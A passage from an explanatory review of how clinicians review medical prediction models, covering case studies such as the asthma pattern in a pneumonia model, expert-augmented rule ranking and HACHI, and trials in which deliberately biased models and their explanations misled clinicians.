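Hospitals rarely left such patients without intensive treatment, so the records can't show whether 18% or 27% is closer to the truth, and a doctor has to decide. Testing the edited model on held-out patients doesn't help either, since they received the same care as the training patients. Caruana (2022) points out in a set of slides that a model's high test accuracy comes partly from predicting these patterns. He also says the unedited model is a good one for a health insurer, who presumably wants to know what will happen under normal care, but it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment.

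Setting the asthma term to zero in a trained model has a different effect from deleting the asthma column and retraining. Caruana and colleagues warn that removing a feature and retraining changes the remaining terms, because features overlap. The terms for wheezing or chronic lung disease could then take on part of the asthma pattern. Editing the trained model leaves those terms unchanged, including any part of the pattern they already contain.

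Like asthma, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received early and aggressive treatment, but wanted to investigate before removing anything from the model. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, adds that the neural network of the 1990s had probably learned the same thing about chest pain. Nobody noticed at the time because the rule-based method had not produced a rule about it, so for twenty years the asthma problem seemed to be the only one.

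The paper describes how to edit the model but reports no trial in which doctors used an edited model. It also doesn't report how many clinicians looked at the asthma rule, so it is closer to a case history than to a study of how clinicians review models.

### Redrawing a curve

*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) presents a browser-based tool for this kind of editing. A doctor selects part of a risk curve and changes its shape. In the published example, the doctor replaces the model's pneumonia risk between ages 81 and 87 with a gradual rise. One panel immediately recalculates the model's performance, and another describes the patients whose predictions have changed, which could show that an edit mostly affects one group. A third panel keeps a history, where the doctor can record the reason for an edit and a colleague can reverse it.

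A later paper on the tool, *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), describes two physicians who used it to edit models of sepsis and pneumonia risk. The team planned to adapt the edited sepsis model for a large hospital. Physicians at two workshops had reacted very favourably to an early prototype. But the two physicians who edited the models were on the research team, and the workshop reactions are not evidence that the edited models are safer for patients.

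The edit to the age curve is also harder to defend than the one for asthma. Caruana and colleagues had noticed a jump in risk at about age 86 in their own pneumonia model. They thought that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently, or that the jump might be an accident of the data. If it is an accident, smoothing it away does no harm. If the oldest patients do receive less treatment, a smooth curve may better reflect how ill they are, but it will understate how many of them currently die. As with asthma, the right shape depends on how the hospital wants to use the prediction, so the reason for an edit is worth recording along with the edit.

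Someone also has to decide which curves to look at when a model has too many to read in full. A doctor could read all 56 terms of the pneumonia model in an afternoon, but Caruana and colleagues also built a model for hospital readmissions with more than 4,000 terms.

### Ranking rules by disagreement

To direct clinicians' attention, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, asked them to estimate risk without seeing the estimate from the data, then investigated where the two estimates differed most.

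The researchers started with the records of 24,508 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital, from a public database called MIMIC, and 17 features that standard severity scores use. An algorithm called RuleFit trained an ensemble of small decision trees to predict death in hospital, and turned each path through a tree into a rule, such as "over 75, with low blood pressure and reduced consciousness". It then fitted a regression that gave most of the rules a weight of zero, leaving 126 rules.

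Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco each received $100 to judge all 126 rules on a website. For each rule, the website showed the typical values and ranges of the patients who matched it, along with the values for all patients. The clinicians rated how matching the rule would affect the risk of death, choosing one of five answers from "highly decrease" to "highly increase". They took 41 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds a rule.

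The team averaged the answers and ranked the rules from the safest group to the most dangerous. It made a second ranking from the share of patients in each group who had actually died. The difference measures the disagreement:

$$\Delta\text{Rank}=\text{Rank}_{\text{data}}-\text{Rank}_{\text{clinicians}}$$

One rule picked out patients with a fast heart rate, healthy kidney values, good oxygen levels and a very low score on the Glasgow Coma Scale, which rates how well a patient responds to speech and touch. Its ΔRank was −43, meaning that out of 126 rules, it ranked 43 places lower in risk by actual deaths than by the clinicians' judgment. Clinicians consider patients with such a low score gravely ill, but these patients died much less often than the clinicians' ranking implied.

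The explanation was that many of the patients had a breathing tube, which prevents staff from assessing the score properly, and the database gave them the lowest possible value, as its maintainers confirmed. The low scores therefore mixed people who were unresponsive with people nobody had been able to test. The original data didn't record who had a tube, so Gennatas and colleagues reconstructed this from a later release. They found that 28% of patients with a score under 8 and no tube died, compared with 19% of patients with a tube.

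A worse problem emerged from another pair of disputed rules, which covered patients whose blood oxygen was high relative to the oxygen they were breathing in. Clinicians considered these patients safe, but more of them had died than the clinicians expected. The oxygen measurement was missing for 54% of all patients, and nearly all of those without a measurement had no breathing tube. The researchers had filled the gaps with the average value, a standard practice. That average fell just below the cut-offs in the two rules, so the patients above the cut-offs were mostly people with a real measurement, about 60% of whom had a tube. Among patients above one cut-off, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without. The model was using the oxygen value as a proxy for the tube, and the clinicians had been right about the patients they had in mind.

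Oxygen was the random forest's most important feature for predicting deaths, and also the most important for predicting the clinicians' answers. A bar chart of feature importance would have put it at the top, and clinicians would have approved, as the cardiologist in the German interviews did of NT-proBNP. The fault came out only because the clinicians were asked about direction and size before they saw the answer.

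Gennatas and colleagues also fed the disagreement back into the model. The simplest way is to drop the most disputed rules. A gentler way is to retrain with a penalty on each rule's weight *c*ₖ:

$$\text{penalty}=\lambda\sum_k \frac{|\Delta\text{Rank}_k|}{s_k}\,|c_k|$$

Here *s*ₖ is the standard deviation of the clinicians' answers about rule *k*. A rule loses more influence when clinicians disagree with the data, and less when they disagree among themselves. The number *λ* sets how far to trust the clinicians over the data, and at zero it ignores them. (The penalty is a cousin of the explanation loss, but it acts on the weights of the rules.)

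Dropping rules made the model worse on held-out patients from the original data. This is unsurprising, because RuleFit had chosen the rules to fit that kind of data. On a later release of the database, dropping the most disputed rules improved the AUC, both for the original patients, whose records the maintainers had rebuilt, and for new patients treated from 2008 to 2012. The smaller set of rules also reached its best performance with about 400 training patients, compared with about 800 for the full set. When the team kept only the 53 rules on which clinicians and data agreed most closely, performance fell, presumably because too few rules were left.

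Testing the model on patients from the same source as the training data would have missed this. A developer who tunes *λ* on such patients will usually end up at zero and conclude that the clinicians have nothing to add. Gennatas and colleagues make this point, and it also limits their own result. All their patients came from one institution, and they had no data from a separate hospital for choosing how many rules to drop.

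Digitale, Franzon and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness*, tried the method again on children in intensive care. Their model predicts whether staff will successfully remove a child's breathing tube twelve hours later. The 25 clinicians, including nurses and respiratory therapists, judged 46 rules and found no major fault in the data. On children from a second hospital in the same health system, the AUC rose from 0.791 to 0.799 after the team dropped the three most disputed rules. Digitale and colleagues call differences of this size unlikely to matter clinically. They also had no spare data for choosing the number of rules, so the 0.799 is the best result from several versions they tried on the same test patients.

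Most of the gain came from dropping a single rule, which by itself raised the AUC to 0.797. The rule described children who had been on a ventilator for only twelve hours and were slightly less sedated than average. No child in that group was successfully taken off the ventilator in the training data. In a ranking of the 46 rules from least to most promising, the rule therefore came 1st based on the training data, but clinicians placed it 43rd. The difference of −42, divided by a standard deviation of 0.65, gives about −65, by far the most extreme value in the study. The success rate for the same group was 20% and 40% in the two test sets, so the zero in the training data was probably due to chance.

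### Faults in how classifiers read pictures

An image classifier has no curves or rules to read, so the dermatologists in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues had only the redrawn images to go by. They found that the five classifiers responded to darker pigment and irregular pigment patterns within a lesion, which dermatologists also look for. The classifiers also responded to attributes that should not affect a diagnosis, such as the texture of the background skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Brown spots on nearby skin fell somewhere between these two groups.

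The evidence for the colour fault is strong, because the team confirmed it by shifting the colours of real photographs. But the team did not retrain the classifiers, so it remains unknown whether a developer could have removed the reliance on colour and texture, or how that would have affected accuracy. A developer can quickly edit a bad asthma term in a pneumonia model, but an image classifier has no equivalent term for pinkness to edit.

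### Objections while the model is still taking shape

*Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a system that involves clinicians earlier, while the model is still being built. HACHI uses an AI agent, a language model that can also run statistical software. The agent reads clinical notes, proposes yes-or-no questions about the patient, answers them for every patient, and fits a simple additive model to the answers. It repeatedly replaces questions with ones whose answers better predict the outcome. A team of clinicians and data scientists then examines the result, changes the instructions or the data, and starts another round.

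One of the two case studies was about children who came to an emergency department after a head injury. Doctors want to find the children with a brain injury without giving the rest a CT scan, because the radiation carries a small risk of cancer. The reviewing team had one paediatric emergency clinician, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They limited the model to five questions.

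| Round | What the agent's five questions asked about | What the team objected to | What the team changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of consciousness, brain bleed, neurological event, whether the note mentions the Glasgow Coma Scale, freedom from seizures | A brain bleed usually shows only on a scan, and mentioning a scale describes the note, not the child | Removed children with an existing diagnosis or scan result, and reworded the questions |
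| 2 | Loss of consciousness, normal coma score at age two or over, convulsions, altered mental state, intact cranial nerves | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required each question's direction to match the language model's medical expectation |
| 3 | Loss of consciousness, earlier mild brain injury, swelling at the back of the head, changes in vision, intact memory | The model worked poorly at one of two hospital campuses | Reweighted the children so that both campuses counted equally |
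| 4 | Loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma, normal gait | None that led to another round | Kept the model |

The first model had an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. When they reviewed the brain bleed cases, they found that half of the children had come from another hospital already diagnosed or scanned. For others, a scan result appeared in notes with an earlier time stamp. The team had filtered the notes by time to prevent this, but the filter failed. On the cleaned data, the same model had an AUC of 0.88.

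The next two models both scored 0.90 and the last one 0.91. Accuracy barely changed after the clean-up, as had happened when the prostate-cancer team imposed its constraints. The change was larger at the smaller Mission Bay campus, where the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86, while it stayed at 0.93 in Oakland. The 0.86 should be treated with some caution, because an earlier preprint by Feng and colleagues gives 0.80 for Mission Bay, for a model with the same five questions and the same weights.

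In HACHI's final model, loss of consciousness has a weight of 1.58, which multiplies the odds of a brain injury by about 4.9. A normal gait multiplies them by 0.8. When set to detect 91% of the injuries, the model correctly identified 81% of the uninjured children. PECARN, the decision rule that emergency departments use most, detected 94% of the injuries and correctly identified 56% of the uninjured children. But a language model applied PECARN to written notes, whereas doctors normally apply it at the bedside, so the comparison probably favors HACHI.

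People found the problems with the bleeds, the coma scale and the wrong direction by reading the model's questions and weights. Reading these would not have revealed the gap between campuses, which was found by calculating the AUC separately for each. The paper usually credits objections to the team as a whole, so it is hard to say how many came from the team's only clinician. The repair in the third round also used a language model to judge which direction each weight should have, so no clinician had to state the expected directions.

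In the other case study, an anaesthetist worked with a data analyst and two data scientists to predict kidney injury after general surgery. The agent's first ten questions were only about the patient, and the AUC was 0.60. The team pointed out that the type of operation often matters more. Adding questions about the surgery raised the AUC to 0.70. The fault was an omission in the instructions, like Mr A's missing weight gain, and a form limited to the displayed features would not have revealed it.

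The team then complained that some questions were too vague for two doctors to answer in the same way. For example, the last round redefined "high-risk surgery" as major abdominal surgery or an expected blood loss above 500 mL. The AUC rose again, to 0.73, which Feng and colleagues take as a sign that precision helped. On patients from a later period, however, the three rounds scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76, so the surgical questions clearly helped but the more precise wording made no visible difference to accuracy. That wording may still help doctors who have to answer the questions themselves. The final model is also only modestly accurate. When set to catch 92% of the kidney injuries, it clears only 31% of the patients who will not have one.

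Each round took the reviewers one to two hours. There was no comparison group in which the agent started again without their comments, so some of the improvement might have come from extra attempts. This is less likely because the preprint reports that running the agent's own search for longer brought no significant gain. The teams also adjusted the procedure after seeing test results between rounds, which tends to slightly inflate later scores on the same data, so the later surgical patients are a better test.

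### When the clinicians were wrong

A disagreement with the data can also expose a mistake by the clinicians. In the study by Gennatas and colleagues, the clinicians ranked two groups of alert patients, mostly over 75 and with healthy kidneys, more than 40 places too high for risk. They also underrated high levels of urea and bilirubin in the blood, signs of failing kidneys and liver, although earlier research had tied both to death in intensive care. The penalty reduces the influence of the sound rules about urea and bilirubin because the formula doesn't account for whether the clinicians or the data are right. The method performed better on later data even though it had discarded some good rules along with the bad ones.

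The conclusion about age is open to doubt because intensive-care units may turn away the frailest of the very old, which would leave patients in the database who are unusually robust for their age. The clinicians could then be right about 80-year-olds in general, even if the data are accurate for those who reach intensive care. Gennatas and colleagues also conclude that the clinicians overrated patients with a slow heart rate and a reduced coma score. But those groups include people with the lowest coma scores, so breathing tubes may explain the disagreement there too.

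Clinicians can also misread the question, and Digitale and colleagues suspect this happened with the rule about children twelve hours into ventilation. The rule meant only that a child still had a breathing tube at that point, but some clinicians may have pictured a child whom colleagues already judged ready to breathe alone, who would have good prospects. If so, the clinicians' most valuable objection rested partly on a misunderstanding, and it improved the model because the training data happened to be misleading too.

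In HACHI, the last head-injury model included a question about whether the child had experienced head trauma, which seems pointless for children who came in because of it. The reviewers read the agent's answers and found that in about 5% of cases nobody knew what had happened, for instance because the child had been alone. They kept the question, though its weight of 0.08 hardly affects any prediction. The anaesthetist thought patients' regular medicines would help predict kidney injury. The agent considered medicines in the last round, but none of the ten final questions is mainly about them.

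Further evidence settled these disputes. Gennatas and colleagues wrote to the database's maintainers and compared patients with and without a tube, and the HACHI team went back to the notes. Another round of voting would not have uncovered the miscoded scores, because the clinicians already agreed that such patients should have been dying more often.

### The faults that nobody reported

The faults involving breathing tubes, leaked scans and the asthma pattern were all real, and people found them by comparing a model with medical knowledge. These cases show that review can work, but not how often it does. The people who published them had mostly built the tool or method they were describing, and a team whose clinicians reviewed a model and found no fault has little reason to publish.

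Even the successful reviews were incomplete. Gennatas and colleagues investigated only the 12 of 126 rules on which clinicians and the data disagreed most. Their method also cannot detect a fault when clinicians and the data agree for different reasons, which might well have happened with oxygen if the missing values had fallen elsewhere. In HACHI's first head-injury model, having no seizures raised the predicted risk. This looks as wrong as the normal coma score that the team objected to a round later, but the published feedback for the first round does not mention it.

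Digitale and colleagues are unusual in reporting a review that found no serious problem, and they take this as a reason to trust their model. But the result could equally mean that the clinicians missed a serious problem. Researchers can only tell which is true if they already know what is wrong with the model, which in practice means deliberately adding a fault before clinicians review it.

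## Experiments on whether clinicians can spot a model's wrong reasons

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan deliberately biased several AI models to test whether explanations would protect clinicians from the models' bad advice. Their randomized trial, published in *JAMA* in 2023, involved 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. The clinicians had to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't take in enough oxygen or remove enough carbon dioxide.

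### Biased predictions with and without heat maps

Each clinician read nine vignettes, or short case descriptions, with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The Hospitalist reported that they judged three possible causes in each case: pneumonia, heart failure and COPD, a chronic disease that narrows the airways. They read the first two vignettes without a model, which gave the researchers a baseline. The next six came with a model's predictions, and the last came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

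Three of the six sets of predictions came from a standard model and three from a biased one. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's copy of the trial's registration, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists the biases.

| Diagnosis | When the biased model always gave it a high likelihood |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more |
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older |
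| COPD | The X-ray had gone through a particular image filter |

Each clinician saw only one of these biases, and the predictions for the other two diagnoses were standard. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with a saliency heat map and 231 to see the predictions alone. The three biases and two displays made six groups.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the clinicians were correct about 73% of the time without a model. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points on its own and by 4.4 points with heat maps. A biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and the heat maps did not make up for the loss, although the researchers had expected them to offset part of it.

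In one example, the heat map for a patient without pneumonia highlighted features outside the lungs, such as bone density, which the model was using to infer the patient's age. Some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia anyway. They may not have looked at the map, or they may have found it odd but followed the prediction regardless. The trial's main outcome, the share of correct diagnoses, can't distinguish between these possibilities. Jabbour also notes that clinicians first have to understand what a heat map means. To object to this one, they had to work out from the highlighted bones that the model was using age.

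A heat map is even less suited to revealing the COPD bias. The filter changed the whole X-ray, so there was no single wrong place for the map to highlight. The same was true of the pink tint in the skin photographs.

The clinicians were also diagnosing patients rather than auditing a model, and each saw only three biased cases. Someone who saw fifty patients over 80, all with a high predicted likelihood of pneumonia, would have had a much better chance of noticing the pattern. The trial is therefore strong evidence that heat maps don't protect clinicians from a biased model during ordinary work, but weaker evidence about a planned review. It still undermines a hope behind the US Food and Drug Administration's request that developers make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it.

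### Correct-sounding text beside wrong advice

The Michigan trial ran from 2022 to early 2023 and tested only heat maps. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with written explanations. Its 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, the people such a tool might help most.

Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four displays: the model's advice alone, advice with a saliency map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice was a single finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether the finding was definitely, maybe or not present. Kayser and colleagues told participants they were working with four different models, although one image classifier produced all the advice. They chose the cases so that 70% of the advice was right.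 The fifth of participants with the best results earned double pay.

Three radiologists had judged whether each piece of advice was right. They separately rated, from 1 to 7, how much of the information in each explanation was factually correct. This "explanation correctness" differs from both plausibility and faithfulness. For example, an explanation can correctly describe a shadow on the lung while naming the wrong disease as its cause and having no connection to what the classifier used.

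Splitting the explanations into a more correct half and a less correct half gives four combinations, each with an example from the study.

| | The advice is wrong | The advice is right |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation is less correct | Revealing. The model wrongly suggests a collapsed area of lung, and the poor explanation helps people notice. | Confusing. The model rightly suggests inhaled material in the lungs, but the poor explanation puts people off. |
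| The explanation is more correct | Misleading. The model wrongly suggests bleeding in the lungs, and the good explanation wins people over. | Convincing. The model rightly suggests pneumonia, and the good explanation supports it. |

Averaged over all the cases, the four displays produced no significant difference in accuracy. The differences appeared when Kayser and colleagues looked at right and wrong advice separately. (They estimated them with a regression that allowed for each participant's skill and each image's difficulty.)

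When the advice was wrong, participants who saw only the text were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those who saw only the map, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both. The worst combination was wrong advice with a fairly correct text, where participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with the model than with no explanation. The same readiness to agree helped when the advice was right and the text was poor, where participants who saw only the text were 6.6 points more accurate than those who saw only the map and 5.7 points more accurate than those who saw both.

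The way the system wrote its explanations may explain some of this. The text generator received the classifier's predicted label along with the image features, and it had learned its phrasing from real radiology reports, so it could write professional-sounding support for a wrong label as easily as for a right one.

Saliency maps worked better as a warning, since a poor map helped participants reject wrong advice. But a map whose quality did not match the correctness of the advice reduced accuracy by 4.9 points. Text and map together did best when the explanation's correctness matched that of the advice, with accuracy 6.3 points higher than with advice alone. Developers can't arrange this match in practice, because they would need to know which advice was wrong, and could then correct it.

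Participants preferred the text, which had the best average rank of the four displays (1.85, where 1 is best). The map had the worst (3.11), slightly behind no explanation. Participants also judged the version with maps to be 17% less accurate than the version with text, although both used the same classifier. A developer who chose a display based on these preferences would have picked the text, which made participants most likely to follow wrong advice.

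The text generator was small by current standards, and the classifier's AUC was only 0.75. The size of the effect may differ for newer models, which write more fluently but may also be wrong less often.

### Reliance, confidence and satisfaction

An explanation can change how much clinicians rely on a model without making them better at judging it. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) studied 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions before and after seeing a system's recommendation. Some recommendations appeared alone, some with a SHAP chart, and some with the chart and a clinical explanation. Each display came with six vignettes, and the researchers varied the order of the displays so that practice and fatigue wouldn't favour one of them.

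The clinical explanation increased acceptance the most. Usability scores, out of 100, rose from about 60 for the recommendation alone to 69 with SHAP and 73 with the clinical explanation added. Trust, satisfaction and usability all correlated positively with acceptance.

The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which records how far a person moves towards a recommendation:

$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{first answer}-\text{final answer}}{\text{first answer}-\text{model's answer}}$$

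Weight of advice measures how far a doctor moves from an initial decision toward the system's recommendation. If a surgeon first plans to order four units of blood, the system recommends two, and the surgeon settles on three, the weight of advice is 0.5. Among senior doctors in the study, the average was 0.34 with the recommendation alone, 0.57 with SHAP and 0.73 with the clinical explanation.

The formula doesn't include the number of units the patient needed, so the score is 0.5 whether two was right and the surgeon improved the order, or four was right and the surgeon made it worse. Greater acceptance is therefore good only if the system's recommendations are usually better than the clinician's own. In the chest X-ray study, people also agreed with the model most often when it came with text, which was harmful whenever the model was wrong.

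In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) count a clinician's reliance on a model as appropriate if the clinician moves towards the model's answer when it is closer to the truth than their own first answer, or does not move towards it when it is further away. They count moving towards a worse answer as over-reliance and ignoring a better one as under-reliance.

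Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar in the UK estimated the age of foetuses from ultrasound images of the head. Clinicians normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so none of the participants had training in judging age by eye. Each participant assessed 65 images without help, 65 with the model's estimate, and 65 with the estimate and an explanation, with at least a day between stages. The explanations matched parts of the image with similar-looking parts of training images.

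| | No model | Model's estimate | Estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in days | 23.5 | 15.7 | 14.3 |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm", out of 5 | – | 3.30 | 3.00 |

The model's estimate clearly reduced the error. Adding the explanation did not significantly change the error, either measure of reliance, or trust. Confidence was slightly higher with the explanation, but Nicolson and colleagues point out that some participants may have felt surer because they were doing the task for the third time. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so the study can't separate the effect of practice from that of the explanation.

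The effect of the explanations also varied widely between participants. With explanations, six of the ten had errors up to 7.1 days smaller than with the estimate alone, while four had errors up to 4.6 days larger. Participants' age, clinical experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Those who found the explanations helpful tended to improve, but there were exceptions. The participant whose error grew most had found it "interesting seeing visually how the AI concluded" the age. With so few people, some of the differences could be due to chance.

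Another participant lost interest in the model after seeing the explanations and stopped looking at its estimates, and this person's error grew by 4.4 days. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, much lower than the clinicians', so ignoring it was usually a mistake. Unconvincing explanations seem to have led this clinician to ignore good advice, whereas written explanations had led the X-ray readers to agree with wrong advice.

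Other studies also find that most of the benefit comes from the model's prediction. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% with saliency maps as well, but the gain from adding the maps was not significant. The review rated only eight of its studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias. The 2023 study *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* found that explanations did not significantly change satisfaction, trust or understanding.

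### Testing the explanation before testing the clinician

Clinicians can't object to a wrong reason that the model's explanation doesn't show, so researchers need to know whether the explanation revealed a fault before blaming clinicians for missing it.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers and drew the saliency map again. The randomized network has lost what it learned, so its map should look very different. If the map hardly changes, it mostly reflects the image itself, perhaps by tracing the edges of the ribs and the heart. Such a map can look anatomically sensible even if the model has learned nothing. Nicolson and colleagues cite research in which many saliency methods' explanations did not depend on the model.

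Passing this check is a minimum requirement, because a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong place. A harder test uses a planted shortcut. A developer adds a small mark to every training image that shows the disease, trains a network, and confirms that removing the mark changes the network's output. The developer then knows the right explanation and can see whether the explanation method finds it. Rahman and colleagues' check with melanoma classifiers followed the same principle.

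People who know about a planted mark can look for it on the map, but a reviewer usually has no such hint. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues came closer to the reviewer's situation by asking people to judge from explanations whether models were ready for use, as Kayser and colleagues describe. Nicolson and colleagues cite work in which explanations were ineffective at finding spurious correlations, the kind of pattern a shortcut relies on.

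Even a map that passes both tests can hide a fault, because it shows which areas of an image affect the model's output but not which features in those areas matter. In a hypothetical hospital, staff use a portable X-ray machine for patients too ill to leave their beds. The machine produces grainy images, and a model learns to treat grain as a sign of pneumonia. If the grain is easiest to detect against the dark lungs, the map will highlight the lungs, where a radiologist would look for pneumonia. The clinician therefore approves the map, which is accurate about the location, even though the model is relying on the grain.

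Low resolution adds to the problem. The classifier in the X-ray study divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid before Grad-CAM drew its map, so each cell covered about 2% of the image. That may be too coarse to separate a small abnormality from a wire or label beside it.

### Finding the evidence that a chest X-ray model used

Newer chest X-ray systems are often vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 11 attribution methods on six such models. They first had to find cases where they knew what evidence the model had used.

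The researchers started with X-rays on which experts had drawn a box around each finding, and asked the model whether the finding was present. If it answered correctly, they used an image generator to remove the finding from inside the box and kept the case only if the answer changed. They then altered the image outside the box and kept the case only if the answer stayed the same. In the remaining 3,940 cases, the model's answer depended on the area inside the box, so a faithful explanation should have highlighted that area.

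Xiong and colleagues scored the methods by taking the area where the highlighted region and the expert's box overlap and dividing it by the total area the two cover. A perfect match scores 100%. The table gives the average scores for direct yes-or-no answers on three collections of X-rays.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
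| Occlusion (covering small patches in turn) | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| MedFocus, the team's own method | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention scored best among the existing methods on two of the collections, but only because it highlighted so much. Its highlighted region always contained nearly all of the expert's box, yet on VinDR-CXR only about 8% of that region was inside the box. A clinician would see the correct spot highlighted along with most of the rest of the chest, and could easily read the map as confirmation.

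MedFocus divides the X-ray into 11 named parts, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart. It blanks out each part, and some combinations of parts, and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes:

$$\Delta_c=\sum_t \max\bigl(0,\ \log p(y_t\mid x)-\log p(y_t\mid x_c)\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the original image, *x*_c is the image without part *c*, and *y*ₜ is the *t*-th word (or piece of a word) in the answer. If blanking out the heart reduces the probability of the one-word answer "yes" from 0.90 to 0.45, Δ is log 2, or about 0.69. MedFocus reports the part with the largest Δ. If no part's removal reduces the probability to below 75% of its original value, MedFocus treats the model as not relying on any single part and highlights the entire image.

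MedFocus intervenes on the model's input by blanking out parts of the image, so it has a better claim to faithfulness than a map that nobody has tested, though its scores are still far from perfect. The benchmark is also a limited test of finding shortcuts because it only includes cases where the model used the right area. A program that drew the expert's box without consulting the model would score 100%, so a high score doesn't show that a method would reveal a model that used the wrong area. MedFocus would probably struggle to name a hospital label or an image filter, since neither is among its 11 parts.

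Few cases passed the filters. In direct-answer mode, only 2.3% of cases were both correct and tied to the expert's box for one general model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B), compared with 4.9% for a version with medical training. The filters also removed the general model's wrong answers and any case it could answer from several areas, so it did not necessarily use bad evidence in the other 97.7%. But Xiong and colleagues conclude that the filters removed some correct answers that the models had reached for the wrong reasons.

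### The dispute over plausibility

Some critics conclude that developers should rely much less on explanations. Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues, whom Nicolson and colleagues quote, recommend "rigorous internal and external validation of AI models" as a more direct way to reach the same goals. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data, and external validation tests it on patients from other hospitals. Weina Jin and colleagues argue that plausibility, or agreement with clinicians, is a poor criterion for an explanation.

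The X-ray results support the objection to plausibility. Wrong advice did the most damage when it came with text that radiologists considered fairly correct. Reviewers who checked only whether the text was medically sound would have approved those explanations. If developers trained the system to produce more text that clinicians approve of, they could make it more persuasive without improving its advice.

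Validation can also miss problems. It might well have confirmed the pneumonia model's asthma pattern, since other hospitals presumably treat pneumonia patients with asthma just as intensively. People recognized that problem by reading the rule.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes the kind of case that defenders of clinical review point to. Deasy and colleagues built a model to predict deaths in intensive care from a large set of hospital records, without choosing the variables in advance. A closer look at the model showed that a visit from a priest strongly predicted imminent death. The visit is a sign that staff or relatives already expect the patient to die. If visiting habits changed, the predictions could become wrong, and the medical team might act too late or treat patients unnecessarily.

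Such examples do not show that clinicians catch gross faults in general. The biases in the Michigan trial were also gross, with one model predicting pneumonia for everyone aged 80 or over, yet heat maps did not restore the clinicians' accuracy. The people who found the asthma and priest problems could see a named feature, and they were examining a model with no patient waiting for a diagnosis. The Michigan clinicians had to interpret a coloured area on one patient's X-ray while making a diagnosis. Any of these differences might explain why one group noticed the fault and the other was misled.

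To test the defenders' claim properly, researchers would have to plant faults in an interpretable model, such as one made of readable risk curves, and ask clinicians to look for them. None of the experiments on heat maps, written explanations or SHAP charts did this. The case for pairing review with interpretable models therefore still depends on faults people happened to find, and nobody has counted the ones they missed.

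The two sides disagree more about clinicians' approval than about their objections. An objection gives developers something to check, which approval does not. The dermatologists' remark about pink photographs, for example, led to a test that would have been informative even if they had been wrong. Developers still need to test an objection before changing the model, because clinicians can dismiss an accurate system, as the sonographer did.

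### Measuring how many faults a review catches

Reviewers' approval of a model would be more informative if developers knew how often the same reviewers object to a faulty one. Developers can measure this by deliberately adding faults to a model, but they have to choose which faults to add.

| Study | What the researchers made wrong | What a clinician should notice |
|---|---|---|
| The Michigan trial | The model | It relies on age, weight or an image filter |
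| *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* | The explanation | The reasons do not fit the patient |
| *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* | The advice | The treatment is unsafe |

In the insulin study, doctors chose a dose on their own, then with the model's recommended dose, and then with a false explanation added. The researchers made the false explanations for ten cases by shuffling the features and their contributions, so a feature might be shown with another feature's contribution. Experts removed any combination that could be true of a rare patient. The doctors did not know the explanations were false.

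This test shows whether doctors pay attention to explanations. But a doctor who ignores the false explanation and accepts a good dose will still treat the patient correctly, so the dose alone would not show whether the doctor noticed that the explanation was false. Shuffled contributions may also be easier to spot than a real shortcut, which usually appears alongside several sensible features.

In the eye-tracking study, physicians examined six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock intensive-care room, with a mannequin in the bed and an experimenter playing the nurse. Some of the AI's treatment recommendations were safe and others were deliberately unsafe. The researchers had first tested the cases on other doctors, who agreed with the safe and unsafe labels 93% of the time. A review needs a similar check, because it would be unfair to mark reviewers down for accepting something that experts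 consider reasonable.

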